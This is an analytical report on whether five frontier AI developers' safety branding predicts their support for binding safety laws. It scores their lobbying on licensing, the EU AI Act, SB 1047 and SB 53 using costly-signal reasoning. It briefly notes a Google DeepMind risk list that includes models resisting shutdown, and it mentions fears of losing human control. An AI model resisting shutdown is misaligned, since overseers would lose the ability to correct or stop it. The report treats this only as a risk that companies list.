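# Frontier AI developers' positions on binding safety laws, and whether safety branding predicts them

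## The developers, the laws and the question

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside China, the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU, the US Congress and several US states have drafted safety rules for these companies, and the companies have tried to shape the rules, stop them or, at times, help pass them.

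This report concerns binding laws, which let a public authority or a court punish a developer that breaks them. Voluntary commitments carry no such penalty, and the company that made them can rewrite them. The American state bills aim to prevent catastrophic harm, which they define as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine legislative and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four recurring duties. A developer has to write a safety framework (a plan for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its models), publish it, test its models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the dangers it finds. The more demanding bills failed, and those that became law stay close to existing industry practice, so a company can back some of these laws without having to change much.

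Some of the five also describe themselves as unusually worried about what they are building. They might therefore want binding laws more than the others do, but their stated worry might also be marketing.

### The five developers

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by a group that included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons for starting the company. The essay argues that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It says the result could be catastrophic if an AI system pursued dangerous goals or made an innocent mistake where the stakes were high. It also argues that safety research needs the largest models, so the company has to build them, which it funds by selling access to its Claude models. The essay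 concedes that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. These are the numerical parameters that outsiders would need to run or modify the model on their own machines.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019, which earns money from ChatGPT and from selling model access to businesses. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter warns of a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI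 later wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". The company released two smaller open-weight models in 2025 and keeps its flagship models closed.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google formed by the merger of DeepMind, a lab started in 2010 to build general AI systems, and Google Brain, Google's in-house research team. Its models go into Google's own products, so it does not depend on model sales alone. Its mission, as stated in Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its language on catastrophe is more technical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability levels at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) drew attention to one risk on Google's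 list, that models might resist being shut down. The Gemini models are closed, while the smaller Gemma models have open weights.

Meta came to AI from social media, and advertising still pays for it, bringing in $59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. It has promoted open weights for longer and more loudly than the other four developers. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). In an essay published the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that the way many AI developers talk is "so filled with doom". But he also lists serious risks,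 including cyberattacks, biological weapons and a loss of human control over superintelligence. His remedy is a balance of power, in which people who all have such systems keep one another in check. A year earlier, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he had expected "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would need to be careful about what it made open source.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. He wanted a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). His rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI's business is the Grok chatbot and the social network X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described its revenue as scant and said much of it came from Musk's other companies. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models. Its stated purpose is to understand the universe, and the warnings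 about AI come mostly from Musk himself. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI progress "a little terrifying" while praising Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world, according to R&D World.

### Ranking the five on safety branding

Safety branding is a developer's public claim that preventing severe harm from AI is central to the company's purpose or how it operates. The claim can be sincere, cynical or a mixture of both. A high rank on branding does not show that a company behaves well. The AI Safety Index, which grades what companies do, gave its top scorer, Anthropic, only a C+ in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

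The evidence for the ranking has to come from outside the companies' record on legislation. Journalists often call Anthropic the safety-focused lab, partly because of its conduct over bills. It would be circular to rank it first for that reason and then find that the first-ranked company behaves distinctively over bills. General policy advice raises the same problem. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favoured independent audits before new releases and government insight into large training runs. Those are views about rules, which are what the ranking is supposed to predict, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

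That leaves founding texts, corporate purpose and leaders' signatures on statements about risk. The most important ones predate all the American state bills, so disputes over the bills cannot have shaped them.

The best-known risk statement is a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the chief executives of three of the five developers among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several of their senior colleagues also signed. An announcement of the release, *Statement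 on AI Extinction*, said that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but "notably not Meta". Two co-founders of xAI signed, but Musk did not announce the company until that July, so their signatures are weak evidence about xAI. Musk is not among the prominent signatories, but he had signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

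Corporate purpose separates the top three more clearly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. The company justifies the Trust by the possibility of "extreme events" and expects it to give managers a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks when they would rather be first to market. One weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

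OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but appoints every director and can replace them at any time. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a safety committee of the Foundation's board can potentially halt a product release. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public but still considers that power critical.

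The wording of OpenAI's mission has moved the other way. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the version in the company's tax filing for 2024 does not mention safety. Every earlier version referred to "safe" AI, and those for 2022 and 2023 also to AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. Anthropic's stated purpose promises responsible development but does not mention safety either. Its first version, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings. OpenAI's change is still meaningful because the company removed an existing reference to safety.

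Google DeepMind has no comparable legal purpose and is part of an ordinary listed company. Its *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its safety framework published since May 2024, but having a framework no longer distinguishes a developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including xAI and Meta. Eight of those policies, including Meta's, set conditions for halting development.

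The resulting order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. Anthropic ranks first because it cites severe harm both in explaining why it exists and in justifying its governance. OpenAI was close behind in 2023, but the gap has widened since. Google DeepMind has the signatures and speaks publicly about responsibility, but with less legal backing. Neither xAI nor Meta makes the central claim. xAI ranks above Meta because of what its founders signed and said as individuals, whereas Meta's chief executive openly rejects the talk of doom. The order of these two is shaky, and a finding that depends on it would deserve little trust.

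This report groups OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic as safety-branded developers, although much commentary sets Anthropic against everyone else. Altman and Hassabis signed the same extinction warning as Amodei, and before Anthropic existed, OpenAI had promised to stop competing under certain conditions. If Anthropic were the only member of the group, anything peculiar to it, such as its customers or its founders' politics, could be mistaken for an effect of branding.

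### How a company takes a position on a bill

In this report, a developer's stance on a bill means what the developer did about it on the record, and when. The dates matter because legislators amend bills, sometimes heavily, and a company that opposed an early version may accept a later one.

The most formal channel is a registered position, which a company files with the legislature. Two common forms are "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". Companies may request the same changes under either form, but the forms differ in where the company stands if the legislature makes none. A company can also write to a legislator or governor, usually giving its reasons and the amendments it wants, though the letter may not ask for a signature or a veto. Companies can also testify at hearings. All of these commit the company when its representative speaks on its behalf, and prepared testimony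 does so more firmly than an answer given under questioning.

Trade associations' positions are harder to interpret. TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress lobby for their member companies but speak in their own names, and a member may never have approved a particular letter. A company can also stay friendly in public while its association fights the bill. But frontier safety bills apply to only a handful of companies, so when an association with hundreds of members opposes one, it is fair to ask which members wanted it to. Unless the members covered by the bill dissociate themselves from that opposition, it counts as evidence of their positions, though weaker evidence than their own statements.

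An executive's personal post commits only the executive. This distinction is harder to draw at xAI, because Musk controls both the company and the network he posts on, but his opinion of a bill is still not a position that a legislature can hold xAI to. A company's silence commits nobody, and may come from indifference, internal disagreement, or satisfaction with what its trade association is already doing.

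Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Signing commits a company more than any letter does, because the regulator can then check whether the company follows the code.

### The seven matters

In rough chronological order, with the dates of the state laws as CSIS gives them, the matters are:

- 2023: proposals to license frontier models, and the negotiations over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act.
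- 2024: California's SB 1047, a broad safety bill with a shutdown requirement, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.
- 2025: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.
- 2025: California's SB 53, a lighter law centred on published safety frameworks, which Newsom signed in September. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December.
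- 2025 to 2026: the campaign to override state AI laws, from a ten-year moratorium that Congress dropped to an executive order in December 2025 and White House proposals in March 2026.
- 2026: liability and audit bills in Illinois and California, among them Illinois's SB 315, which makes third-party audits compulsory.
- 2026: bills in Congress on frontier AI.

The override campaign runs in the opposite direction from the rest. A developer that wants to keep binding rules has to oppose it.

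### The question

Does a developer's rank on safety branding predict how far it supports rules that bind the developer itself? This question excludes much of what companies call AI policy, such as export controls on chips, which fall mainly on other firms, and public funding for model testing, which doesn't require a developer to do anything. Support should also count for more when a law would make the developer do or risk something beyond its existing voluntary practice.

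If safety branding predicts support for binding safety laws, Anthropic should be the most supportive of the five developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should be more supportive than xAI and Meta, and this order should hold even when a law would be expensive for them. If Anthropic supports such laws but OpenAI and Google DeepMind resist them as hard as Meta does, then Anthropic differs from the others, but branding in general predicts little.

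With only five companies, the test is coarse. There are 120 ways to order them, so the branding ranking would perfectly match a ranking by support by chance once in 120 times. The chance of a match with at most one swap between neighbours is 5 in 120, or about 4%. With at most two swaps it is 14 in 120, or nearly 12%, which is too likely by chance to be strong evidence. The seven matters add less evidence than seven independent tests would, because the same few companies, often with the same policy staff, took part in most of them. Even a close match would not show whether the support is explained by the branding or by something that goes with it, such as a company's business model.

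## How to score a developer's support for a binding law

A company may endorse a safety law because it wants the law or because it wants credit for backing it, and its press release will read much the same either way. The endorsement is evidence that the company wants the law only if a company that just wanted the credit would have been unlikely to endorse it.

### Costly signals

Game theorists call an action that passes this test a costly signal. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains the reasoning for disputes where one side wants to prove its resolve. Weak actors have an incentive to pretend to be strong, so claiming strength proves little. But an actor that cares little about an issue won't give up much for it, so only those who care will send a costly enough signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science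 paper, starts from the same problem, that people can't credibly reveal private information if others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. For an AI developer, that information is how much profit it would give up for safety.

A little algebra shows when an endorsement is informative. Suppose a company gains R in reputation by endorsing a bill and loses K at once, for instance because politicians who dislike the bill turn against it. The law would cost the company L, and the endorsement raises the chance that the bill passes by p. A company that cares about safety also puts a value V on having the law. An insincere company, for which V is zero, endorses when R is larger than K + pL. A sincere one endorses when R + pV is larger than K + pL. The endorsement separates them only when

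R < K + pL < R + pV.

If the law would change little for the company (small L), or if the endorsement can't affect the outcome (p near zero), an insincere company will endorse too, unless the political harm K is high. If the downside of endorsing exceeds R + pV, a sincere company also keeps quiet, so its silence doesn't prove it is indifferent.

A company's endorsement of a bill is stronger evidence of sincerity when fewer insincere companies would endorse it. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of being sincere, and that 80% of sincere companies would endorse a certain bill. An endorsement raises that chance to 57% if 60% of insincere companies would also endorse the bill, and to 89% if only 10% would.

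A law's cost to a company also has to be compared with its cost to rivals. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, believes that some large companies exaggerate fears of existential risk to lobby for rules that lock out smaller competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes his remarks in its evidence. Mensch has an interest in this argument because he runs one of those smaller competitors, but that doesn't make it wrong. If a law hurts a company's rivals more than the company itself, L can be negative, and the company's endorsement is then no evidence of concern about safety.

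A law that exempts small developers is less open to this objection. But among large developers, those that already do what the law requires have to change the least. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) and its published reports on its models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Those documents are good evidence of Anthropic's existing practice, so they also show that it was endorsing a law that would require less change from it than from a company without such practices.

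CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, spend money at the outset that it cannot recover, accept continuing costs such as regular verification, or pay up front for something that may later recoup its cost, such as more interpretable models.

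A voluntary safety pledge mostly serves to limit a developer's later choices, but developers have so far faced few consequences for abandoning one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. A company can't rewrite a law in the same way, so its support for a binding law may be better evidence of its commitment to safety than a pledge with identical wording.

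Vague support counts for much less. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as coming from how a community uses it rather than from what the words denote. On this view, a statement in favour of sensible regulation carries almost no information once companies on both sides of a bill make it.

### The scale

The scale below is this report's own. It keeps the strength of a law apart from the company's attitude to it. Bindingness runs from 0 to 3:

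| Level | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Voluntary: the company can change or drop the commitment. |
| 1 | Disclosure: the company must publish a safety plan that it writes itself. |
| 2 | Checked compliance: the company must keep to its plan, and an outside body checks whether it does. |
| 3 | Control or liability: a regulator can block a model, or the company is liable for harm. |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, illustrate level 0. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published theirs by June 2026, but Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not. Neither faced a legal penalty under the commitments.

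A law with several duties gets the level of the strongest duty that would apply to the developer. Laws that punish a company for departing from its own plan but provide no outside check stay at level 1, because the authorities would depend heavily on the company or its staff to report a breach.

Stance runs from −2 to +2:

| Score | What the company does |
|---|---|
| +2 | Active support: it endorses the bill in its own name and without conditions. |
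| +1 | Qualified support: it considers the bill worth passing on balance, but has reservations. |
| 0 | Silence or neutrality, including "support if amended" while the legislature has not made the changes. |
| −1 | Conditional or indirect opposition: "oppose unless amended", or opposition by a trade association that the company does not disown. |
| −2 | Active opposition: it opposes the bill outright in its own name, or asks for a veto. |

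Each version of a bill gets its own entry. A request for amendments that would lower the bill's level counts as −1, even if the company files it as "support if amended". Otherwise a developer could earn a neutral score by offering to support a bill only if its enforcement provisions were removed. An executive's personal post goes in a note beside the company's score. Support for a proposal to override state laws scores as negative and opposition as positive, unless the federal law replacing them is at least as binding.

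Two more entries, written in words, go beside the scores. The first is the added burden, meaning what the law would make this developer do or risk beyond its existing practice. This differs between companies even under the same law.

The other is timing. Before a bill passes, a company can still affect its text and the votes. After a state legislature passes it, the governor can still veto it, so a letter may matter a great deal then. Once the governor signs it, praise can't affect whether the law exists, though a company can still influence how officials apply it. Dates are an imperfect guide to influence, since a bill may be certain to pass or fail weeks before the vote.

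Multiplying bindingness by stance and adding up the results would be misleading, because the numbers only rank positions. The step from level 1 to level 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3, and three endorsements of weak laws may not equal one endorsement of a strong law. A total would also cancel support for one bill against opposition to another, so a very active company could get the same zero as a silent one.

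### A worked example

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical companies. Alder advertises its caution and already publishes a safety plan, while Birch does neither. Their legislature is considering a Plan Bill, which would require every large developer to publish a safety plan (level 1), and a Licence Bill, which would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model (level 3). Each company takes its position on each bill before it passes.

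| | Plan Bill (level 1) | Licence Bill (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | +2: endorses it. Added cost: almost none. | −2: writes a letter against it. Added cost: high. |
| Birch | −1: its trade association opposes it. Added cost: moderate. | +1: testifies that it is worth passing, with reservations. Added cost: high. |

Which company scores higher depends on how the stances are combined. Counting full endorsements puts Alder ahead by one to none. Adding up the stances gives a tie at zero. Multiplying each stance by the level of the bill before adding gives Alder 2 − 6 = −4 and Birch −1 + 3 = 2, which puts Birch well ahead.

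The cost entries are more useful than any of these totals. Suppose the Plan Bill would cost Alder $100,000 a year, and Alder's endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The expected cost of endorsing is $20,000 a year, which a company might readily spend on publicity. If the Licence Bill would cost Birch $200 million a year, and Birch's testimony raises that bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected cost of testifying is $2 million a year. That is a hundred times as much, so Birch's lukewarm testimony is better evidence of concern about safety than Alder's warm letter.

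That conclusion would not hold if everyone knew that a committee was about to kill the Licence Bill, because Birch would then risk almost nothing by testifying. Alder's letter would lose the little weight it has if it arrived after the governor had signed. The stance score would not change in either case.

### What the maximum penalties amount to

Fines are the easiest part of a law's cost to compare. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

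Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a single penalty under SB 53.

| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act, cap |
|---|---|---|
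| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | at least $15 million (3%) |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | $600 million (3%) |

What a company actually pays could differ from either maximum. The California figure applies to each violation, so repeated breaches could multiply it, and an authority may fine far below its cap or not at all. Still, a large developer that endorses SB 53 takes on little financial risk from the fines. The law burdens such a company mainly through the work of complying, the required disclosures and the embarrassment of a public breach. At level 3, fines are an even poorer measure of the burden, because losing the right to release a model could cost more than any fine.

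SB 53's penalty also changed while companies were taking positions on the bill. An early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the penalty as "unspecified". eWeek's report on Anthropic's endorsement gave a maximum of $10 million for repeated, knowing breaches tied to catastrophic risk. The maximum in the final law is $1 million. Companies that endorsed SB 53 on different dates may therefore have endorsed quite different penalties.

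### Two existing scorecards

The AI Safety Index and the website AI Lab Watch track how developers respond to proposed laws. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which publishes the Index, is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The Index's summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on policy engagement covers public statements, consultation responses, testimony, help with drafting rules, and membership of trade associations that lobby on safety laws. It also lists political funding, including a $20 million donation by Anthropic. A year earlier, the indicator had a blunter title, *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025).

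Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain; another is whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Expert reviewers give each company a single letter grade for the whole domain and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so policy engagement has no grade of its own.

The resulting grade can seem inconsistent with a company's record on legislation. Google DeepMind received a B− for information sharing, and the grading guide describes a B company as one that "publicly supports most safety initiatives". But the policy evidence lists no safety bill that Google DeepMind backed, while it lists opposition to SB 1047 by the company and opposition to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 by industry groups linked to Google. The grade presumably depends more on other factors, such as signing the EU Code of Practice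 and answering FLI's survey. FLI's evidence is therefore a better guide than the letter grade to how a company treats binding laws.

AI Lab Watch, largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies' safety practices as percentages and kept a separate record of their policy advocacy. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), his summary of that record, lists registered positions, letters, trade association campaigns, super PACs and the policies that companies propose themselves, but gives no scores. It describes the form of a company's position more precisely than FLI does. On SB 1047, for example, Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta "Concerns" and Anthropic, at first, "Support If Amended". Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the bills of 2026.

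FLI's scorecard records no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53, while Stein-Perlman's records opposition. Both FLI and Stein-Perlman had seen the letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent to Governor Newsom in August 2025. Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. FLI class​ifies the letter under preemption rather than as a stance on SB 53. Stein-Perlman's reading is closer to the letter's practical effect, because a developer that had signed either document would not have had to meet California's separate requirements.

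FLI is more generous to Anthropic than Stein-Perlman is. It describes the company's chief executive as cautiously supportive of the final SB 1047. Stein-Perlman classes Anthropic as neutral because the company wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but that it was not certain. On the scale above, the letter scores +1, close to the border with 0. FLI has no entry for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, but *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* notes criticism of the act from Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work.

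The Future of Life Institute is harder on Anthropic over preemption than Stein-Perlman is. The institute's winter 2025 evidence sheet treats Anthropic's stated preference for federal rules over a patchwork of state ones as a departure from the company's earlier position. Stein-Perlman lists Anthropic as opposed to preemption. A company can consistently prefer federal rules and oppose preemption if it wants a federal law but objects to overriding state laws before one exists.

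The timing of a developer's support needs its own record, as Meta's entry on SB 53 shows. FLI found no public stance, but Stein-Perlman quotes Meta calling the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it. Without the date, readers could mistake the remark for support given before the bill passed.

Both scorecards come from people who want stronger safety rules. FLI promotes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and marks companies on whether they endorse that statement. One of FLI's seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the group, then called Encode Justice, among the sponsors of SB 53.

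FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but a bill's sponsor has an interest in how companies treated the bill. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so it is unclear whether Revanur's views affected the information-sharing grades.

Stein-Perlman openly worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. His commentary is partisan, and he calls OpenAI's letter on SB 53 deceitful. He also criticizes Anthropic, writing that every American frontier developer opposes strong regulation to some degree and that Anthropic basically opposes rules that go beyond transparency. He is biased more towards regulation than towards any one company. A developer with a sound objection to a badly drafted bill would get little sympathy from him or from FLI.

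Both scorecards also depend on what companies do in public. It seems to Stein-Perlman that the companies are even more hostile to regulation in private. But a commenter in *Questions for labs*, an online discussion of what to ask AI companies, argues that it can be fine for a company to take somewhat different positions in public and in private. A company's public stance could therefore look better or worse than its private lobbying warrants, and neither scorecard can correct for that.

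## Licensing proposals and lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft recommended licences in Washington while lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties under the EU's draft AI Act. The US Congress had no bill on frontier models, so a developer could recommend almost any rule there without having to comply with its details. EU legislators were already deciding which of the AI Act's duties would apply to models like GPT-4.

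### The licensing proposals

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, advised the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Developers would have to test those models before release, with help from outsiders, and publish the results. His wording covered a wide range of options, from registration, which only requires a company to tell the government about a model, to licensing, which requires it to wait for permission. Fortune (2025) reported that he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models at the hearing on 16 May 2023, and contrasted this with his call two years later for regulation that "does not slow us down".

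The law firm Pillsbury named the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. IBM disagreed with the approach. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to write rules for particular uses of AI rather than regulate the technology itself (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Six days after the hearing, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could start following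 such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

In the same post, OpenAI proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below the threshold without licences or audits. Quartz quoted it as saying that the risks of existing models were "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and The Decoder quoted its warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". Quartz found it unclear which models would fall below the threshold. If GPT-4, then two months old, did, OpenAI would not have needed a licence until it built a much stronger model.

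Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, filled in more of the detail. In a policy blueprint dated 25 May 2023, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them. A developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- have internal and external experts test it before release, with several checkpoints along the way
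- limit deployment according to the risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards

Data centres that tested or ran these models would need their own licences, with requirements such as cybersecurity and physical security. Operators might also have to verify their customers' identities and report very large uses of computing power. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on the computing power used in training, then soon replacing it with one based on capabilities, because more efficient algorithms would make the computing threshold obsolete.

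Google's policy paper from the same month, which Microsoft's blueprint quotes, recommended that governments direct existing sectoral regulators to update their rules for AI. That recommendation is compatible with licensing a few frontier models but doesn't include it. Microsoft credited leaders at Google and Anthropic with "important ideas" that would help in developing standards, and cited only Altman on licences. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought of licensing. Meta's 2023 requests are clearest in its European lobbying.

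### A strict rule that was cheap to support

A licence belongs at level 3 on the bindingness scale, because the regulator could refuse or revoke it. But nobody had drafted a bill. Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, and Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* judged that Altman's proposal was not ready. In the costly-signal formula, the law's cost to OpenAI (L) may have been huge, but Altman's testimony could barely raise the chance (p) that it would pass. If licensing would have cost OpenAI $1 billion and the testimony raised that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost of testifying was $1 million. Testifying did OpenAI even less harm politically. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". A company that cared only about its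 reputation would have had good reason to give the same testimony.

Microsoft took a slightly bigger risk in September. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had released a legislative framework that included licences from an independent oversight body. Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), supported that approach in his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, but noted that many important details remained open. This is qualified support for a level 3 rule, +1 on the stance scale. Because the framework was only an outline, Microsoft could still have opposed the eventual bill over its details without contradicting itself.

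### OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned some uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses and left most other AI alone. The high-risk duties included transparency, traceability and human oversight. These rules suited a program built only to sort job applications, but customers can use a general-purpose model for that or for low-risk tasks such as writing birthday cards. In 2022 legislators began to ask whether the company that builds such a model should carry some of the high-risk duties itself.

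OpenAI did not want its models to count as high-risk by default. In September 2022 it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes.

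Some of OpenAI's objections were sound. One draft clause exempted a provider that prohibited high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that a company could then keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that prohibited high-risk uses, periodically checked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. It also wanted to make safety fixes without a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and offered to undo any fix that turned out to be harmful.

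OpenAI's other requests would have narrowed the high-risk category. It agreed that an AI system that makes hiring decisions belongs there, but not one that helps people write job descriptions or exam questions. Perrigo traced what became of three requests in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023:

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
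| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. | The earlier wording to that effect was gone. Providers of "foundation models" had a shorter list of duties. |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". | The amendment was gone. |
| Leave out systems that only assist people in education and employment. | An exemption covered systems that merely aid human decisions. |

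This was Parliament's negotiating position and not yet the law. The match doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since larger companies wanted some of the same ones. Some members of Parliament had their own doubts about labeling text generators high-risk. The conservative Axel Voss complained that the label would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the later addition of a separate category for foundation models.

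The white paper still scores −1 on the stance scale, because OpenAI asked legislators to take its main products out of the strictest category that might have applied to them. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarized the message as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI also proposed conditions for the exemption. OpenAI could also argue that it was consistent, because it wanted strict rules for future systems and thought GPT-3 was not dangerous enough to need them. Altman's remarks in London in May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony, are harder to defend. He told reporters that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat soon afterwards.

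### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Microsoft were lobbying on the EU AI Act before OpenAI was. DataEthics reported that Google vice president Marian Croak argued in April 2022, at a conference Google sponsored, that general-purpose models should not have to meet the Act's high-risk rules. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that Microsoft told the Czech government, which then chaired the Council of member states, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. By early 2023, Parliament and Council had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributed the delay to the industry's lobbying.

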